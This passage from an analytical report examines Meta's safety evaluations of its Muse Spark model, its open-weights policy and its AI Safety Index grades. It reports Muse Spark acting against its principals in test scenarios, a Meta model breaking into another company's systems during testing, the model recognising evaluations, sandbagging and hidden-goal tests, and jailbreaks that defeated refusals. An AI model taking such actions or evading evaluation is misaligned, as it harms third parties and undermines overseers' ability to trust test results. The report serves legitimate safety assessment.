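| The hacking uplift trial could detect only large effects | Yes | Yes |
| The Llama 4 card had no scores or methods | Yes | No, Meta has to publish more |
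| Nobody independent checked Meta's evaluations | Yes | No, an outsider has to check them |
| Meta's thresholds were too high or too vague | Yes | No, Meta has to say what result would count |
| Meta did not test maliciously fine-tuned versions | Mainly if someone steals the weights | Yes |
| Later techniques can make the model more capable | Partly, but Meta can restrict the model | Partly, if Meta leaves a safety margin |
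| Strangers can train away the refusals | Only if someone steals the weights | No |
| Meta cannot see or block people who misuse the model | Only if someone steals the weights | No |
| Nobody can recall the weights | Only if someone steals the weights | No |

Six of these criticisms apply fully to a closed model. Better tests would answer only three of them: the missing tools, the missing risks and the insensitive trial. The other three could remain even if Meta ran excellent tests in private, because it could still publish no scores, let nobody check its work and never say what result would stop a release.

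The entries about theft depend on how well Meta guards its weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes an inventory of the weights, limits on who can read or change them, and staff who watch for theft. These descriptions are too general for outsiders to judge how likely a theft is.

### Whether open weights explain the F in 2024

Some press coverage attributed Meta's F in the first AI Safety Index largely to its open models. The published scores allow a rough check.

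The index counts downloadable weights mainly under Current Harms, where Meta scored 1.18 and the best company got a B-, worth 2.7. If openness explained that whole gap, which is a generous assumption, keeping its weights private would have raised Meta's score in the domain by 1.52. Its overall score, the average of six domains, would have risen by a sixth of that, from 0.65 to about 0.90. Meta would have received a D- and placed fifth of six, just ahead of xAI.

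So the claim is true in a narrow sense. Open weights may have made the difference between an F and a D-, but Meta was only 0.05 points short of a D-, and raising its grade in any one domain by a single step would have been enough. Meta scored zero for transparency. If it had matched xAI's 2.23 there, its overall score would have risen by 0.37 to about 1.02, a D. The zero for transparency therefore lowered Meta's overall score more than its open weights did, even on the generous assumption.

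This calculation leaves out any marks panellists took off for openness in other domains. They also criticised openness under Governance & Accountability and discussed it under Existential Safety. If they took off a full grade point in each of those domains too, removing the penalty would bring the overall score to about 1.23, which is still a D. But closing the model would also have removed any credit Meta got for private hosting and for giving researchers access. Nobody outside the panel can work out the true effect on the score.

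### What Meta found when it tested Muse Spark

In July 2025, a year after his letter defending open-source AI, Mark Zuckerberg had already written in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta has not given up open release altogether. Its 2026 framework still lists sharing weights among the benefits of an open approach and has rules for doing so. Meta's reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed may have been commercial as well as safety-related, so the decision doesn't show that Meta accepted its critics' case.

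Meta concluded that Muse Spark, without safeguards, reached the high level for chemical and biological risk, based partly on tests of practical scientific knowledge. One of these was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and slightly above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). Meta wrote that such results were substantially better than those of human experts. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a score of 26.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download.

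Meta also tested Muse Spark on what it called bottlenecks, the difficult steps an attacker would have to complete. These covered acquiring, producing and delivering chemical or biological agents, and the practical side of carrying out an attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on the chemical tasks, 50.0% on the biological tasks and 92.0% on the tasks about carrying out an attack. These tests measure the danger more directly than a science quiz does, although a model can describe a step correctly without enabling a novice to do it.

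Meta changed how it reached its conclusion as much as it changed the tests. With Llama 3, it looked for significant uplift, did not find it, and treated the risk as low. With Muse Spark, it treated the risk as high because it concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to an attack. A weak or inconclusive test therefore no longer automatically favoured release, which answers one of the main objections to Meta's earlier approach, at least in this domain.

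The lack of a human uplift trial also became less important. Future of Life Institute staff found no such trial for Muse Spark, although Meta had run two for Llama 3. A company needs good evidence of low uplift to release a model without special safeguards, but if it already treats the model as dangerous, evidence about the safeguards matters more.

Meta's hacking tests had also improved. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta gave Muse Spark a computer running Kali Linux, which comes with many hacking tools, and let it install others. Meta also measured how scores changed with up to 30 attempts. In the tests for Code World Model a few months earlier, models had only a command line and Python. Muse Spark solved an average of 65.4% of the Cybench hacking challenges on the first attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% on nearly the same challenges. In another test,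 Muse Spark solved none of ten longer attack scenarios. Meta rated the hacking risk as moderate or lower because it judged the model far from able to automate the attacks described in its framework.

For several tests, Meta used a "helpful-only" version of the model that had not learned to refuse, which removed the doubt about refusals that affected the Llama 3 trials. Some weaknesses in elicitation remained. Staff at the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta ran sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, so those scores are lower bounds. This matters little because Meta rated that domain high anyway.

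### Risks that Llama 4's card had left out

Meta's tests for loss of control covered both AI research and scheming, which Llama 4's card had left out. Meta tested Muse Spark's research ability with machine-learning competitions and research tasks. The model scored 15.8 on the competitions, compared with 18.6 for GPT-5.4 and 52.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, though Meta suspected that Claude had memorized some winning solutions. Meta concluded that Muse Spark couldn't do the sustained, creative work needed to speed up AI development beyond people's ability to evaluate it.

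To test for scheming, Meta looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and checked whether Muse Spark could pursue a hidden goal while doing another task. Meta found too little evidence of sandbagging to change its conclusions, and the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal without its main work getting noticeably worse.

Some of the report's results were unflattering. In scenarios that gave models a motive to act against the people they worked for, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta argued that this result did not yet apply to its assistant, which had little freedom to act on its own. Meta could have left the figure out to reassure people, so its inclusion is some evidence that the report is candid.

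Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark before release, found that the model recognised tests more often than any other it had examined. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being evaluated, its test results may make it look safer than it is. This problem affects both closed and open models, but had barely featured in earlier criticism of Meta.

Meta followed up by checking how often Muse Spark wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The model did so in 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks, but only 2.0% on Meta's internal ones. Meta found signs that the suspicion had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of those three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model.

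The difference between public and internal tests supports Meta's conclusion, because the model was less likely to recognise the dangerous capability tests Meta relied on most. But the figures count only suspicions that the model wrote down. Meta warned that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. More realistic private tests and studies of the model's internal workings would help.

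### Safeguards that depend on Meta's servers

Meta released Muse Spark because it judged that safeguards reduced the chemical and biological risk to moderate or lower. The safeguards were refusing dangerous requests, detecting and deterring people who keep trying, and monitoring users' behaviour over time for worrying patterns. Only the refusals could be built into a downloaded model, and fine-tuning could remove them.

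Meta reported that its assistant refused 98.0% of the hazardous biology requests in BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Meta tested the complete Meta AI service, including its extra filters and instructions. Someone who downloaded the weights would get only the model.

Refusing a plain request is also easier than resisting someone who keeps changing tactics. In a general test of forbidden requests, not limited to weapons, Meta used another language model to attack its model over several messages, adapting its approach along the way. The attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A separate team of human testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch.

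These results show why monitoring and quick fixes matter to Meta's conclusion. If a person needs twenty messages to get past the refusals, Meta has a chance to notice, and it can block a successful method for everyone at once. Meta could do neither if the person had a private copy of the model.

Under the 2026 framework, Meta has to update its risk report if it moves a model from a closed service to open release. For Muse Spark, Meta would have to show that the risk stayed moderate without monitoring and after people had tried to train away the model's refusals. Given what Meta found before adding safeguards, this would be very difficult, so the framework would probably rule out publishing the weights.

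Supporters of open release could still reply that a comparable model was already available. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the bottleneck tests. One of them scored lower than Muse Spark on the chemical tasks (53.3%), higher on the biological tasks (56.3%) and the same on carrying out an attack (92.0%). Publishing Muse Spark's weights might therefore have added little to what attackers could already download.

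Meta didn't treat this as a reason to rate Muse Spark as moderate. Its 2025 framework included existing AI models in the baseline, but the 2026 framework covers outcomes that people could not bring about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Under that wording, a dangerous ability doesn't become acceptable just because another model already has it. This largely answers the objection that Meta could raise the risk a little with each model and call every increase insignificant.

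Keeping Muse Spark closed also allowed Meta to test less. Its tests left out malicious fine-tuning because users could not get the weights. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help highly skilled groups develop new kinds of biological weapons, partly because it offered no API for the model. Both choices are reasonable for a chat assistant, but they leave gaps that would become serious if someone stole the weights.

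### How the grades changed

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade in the AI Safety Index rose from D to D+ for Risk Assessment and from D+ to C- for Safety Frameworks. Its grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D-.

The one-step rise for Risk Assessment seems small, since Meta went from a few paragraphs on Llama 4 to more than 150 pages on Muse Spark. On the institute's written scale, Muse Spark's report looks closer to a C than a D. But some panellists may have given more weight to the missing manipulation tests, the lack of an independent review or how well Meta controlled the harms it found.

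The change in grades can't show how much keeping the best model closed helped, because Meta also wrote a far longer report, adopted a new framework, arranged more outside testing and answered the institute's survey between the two editions. The institute also added two indicators to Current Harms and one member to its panel. The new indicators and the missing benchmark results for Muse Spark make the lower Current Harms grade weak evidence about the effect of openness.

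Comparing companies within the same edition avoids some of these problems. The Future of Life Institute recorded whether each company had published the weights of its leading model:

| Company | Weights of leading model | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Private | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Private | C+ | C |
| Meta | Private | D+ | D- |
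| xAI | Private | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Private | F | C- |
| Z.ai | Public | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | Public | F | D- |
| Mistral | Public | F | F |

Keeping weights private isn't enough to earn a good grade for testing. Alibaba kept the weights of its best model private and still got an F for Risk Assessment, because the institute found almost no dangerous capability tests. The three companies that published the weights of their best models also got an F, but they too had published hardly any such tests, so openness may not have affected those grades.

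Z.ai published its best model's weights and still got a better grade than Meta in the Current Harms domain, where openness directly affects the grade. So publishing weights doesn't by itself put a company at the bottom of that domain, although Z.ai might have scored higher with a closed model.

Meta began to report its tests more fully before it closed its flagship model, which suggests that fuller reporting does not require a closed model. In September 2025, it published the weights of its Code World Model together with test scores and comparisons, and Stein-Perlman called the report Meta's best so far. The index grades companies on their leading models, so Meta's December 2025 grade for Risk Assessment rested mainly on Llama 4.

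### What reviewers still criticised

In July 2026, reviewers praised Meta's framework for strong threat modelling. According to the Future of Life Institute, they also criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds, narrowing the range of risks it covered, having no mechanism for auditing the framework and weakening its commitment to pause. All four criticisms would apply equally to a closed model, and no single test would resolve any of them.

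Meta's framework defines high risk in words rather than scores, as a substantial contribution to a threat scenario, and Meta withholds the scenarios' full details for security reasons. Muse Spark's biology scores were high enough to cause concern, but readers can't tell how low they would have had to be for Meta to rate the model as moderate risk.

The same problem affects the safeguards. When Meta tested Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that uses several AI agents and reasons for longer, refusals on BioTIER fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, so the share of hazardous requests that got through more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.6%. Meta still judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower and described the refusals as state of the art. That description may be right, since Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 95.4%, but matching a competitor doesn't show that a safeguard is good enough. Meta gave no refusal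 rate below which it would have withheld the model.

Meta includes a risk in its framework only if there is a plausible path to the harm, the harm would be catastrophic, people can't currently cause it without general-purpose AI, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says it deals with other serious harms, such as those that build up gradually, through separate processes.

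The criteria keep the framework focused on outcomes that Meta can test for, but they could leave out large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which might do great damage slowly. However, Meta also added loss of control in 2026, so the framework covered more kinds of danger than the 2025 version, even if its criteria were still restrictive.

Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk both assign a model's risk level and decide whether Meta can deploy it. An internal governance team periodically reviews the company's risk management, and the board oversees compliance more generally. Reviewers objected that the board had no stated power over deployment decisions. Also, nobody outside Meta had to confirm that it had followed its framework.

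An Illinois law, SB 315, may partly fix this. According to the Future of Life Institute, from January 2028 it will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish at least a redacted version of the audit. The auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, but if the framework sets no numerical threshold, the auditor will have nothing precise to check the company's judgment against.

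In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the critical level. In its 2026 framework, Meta calls its response at that level "Develop with Mitigations" and says it will continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. This replaces a clear promise to stop with a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Meta also made the critical level easier to reach. Under the old rule, a model had to uniquely enable a threat scenario. Now a model also counts as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one. The change partly addresses SaferAI's objection that the old rule would let Meta continue developing a model if a rival's was equally dangerous. Meta would have to act sooner but would have more freedom over what to do.

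Reviewers also complained that developers in general were making their commitments depend on what competitors did, and they described Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes this way. The complaint applies less to Meta, because its table of risk thresholds contains no such condition.

Meta did better than OpenAI on the timing of outside tests. It told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing Muse Spark before employees across the company began using it. OpenAI said outside testing of its model ended only after broad internal use had begun. The timing matters because a model can cause some kinds of harm, such as sabotaging research, while only the developer's own staff have access.

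### Later Muse models and a break-in during testing

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, the date of the report on Muse Spark Contemplating, so readers can learn little from the July grades about how Meta has assessed its later models.

For Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta reran only the tests it thought longer reasoning was likely to affect. It did not repeat the practical hacking tests and assumed that the new version was no better at them. Meta argued that people could use the model only through a chat window, without the tools needed for a real attack. Meta had also tested the original Muse Spark with such tools and found that the model fell well short of the high level.

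Reusing the old hacking results is a sensible way to save effort, but it means the claim about hacking ability rests on reasoning instead of measurement. Several agents working together might manage a task that one could not. Results also changed in both directions between versions on the tests that Meta did repeat. The score for honesty under pressure fell from 89.1% to 82.5%, while scores on five of six chemistry and biology tests rose. If Meta later connects the model to more powerful tools, the old hacking results will be a poor substitute for new ones.

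In August, CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test. Meta confirmed the incident. Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents involving their own models.

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent damage during a test, because the developer is running the model itself. A hacking test can measure the model's ability accurately and still be unsafe if the model can reach real computers. Meta could address this danger by isolating its tests more securely and having someone ready to stop them.

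Outsiders can check whether Meta keeps the promise in its 2026 framework to promptly update a model's preparedness report if a change in circumstances, such as a major incident involving the model, materially alters its risk assessment.
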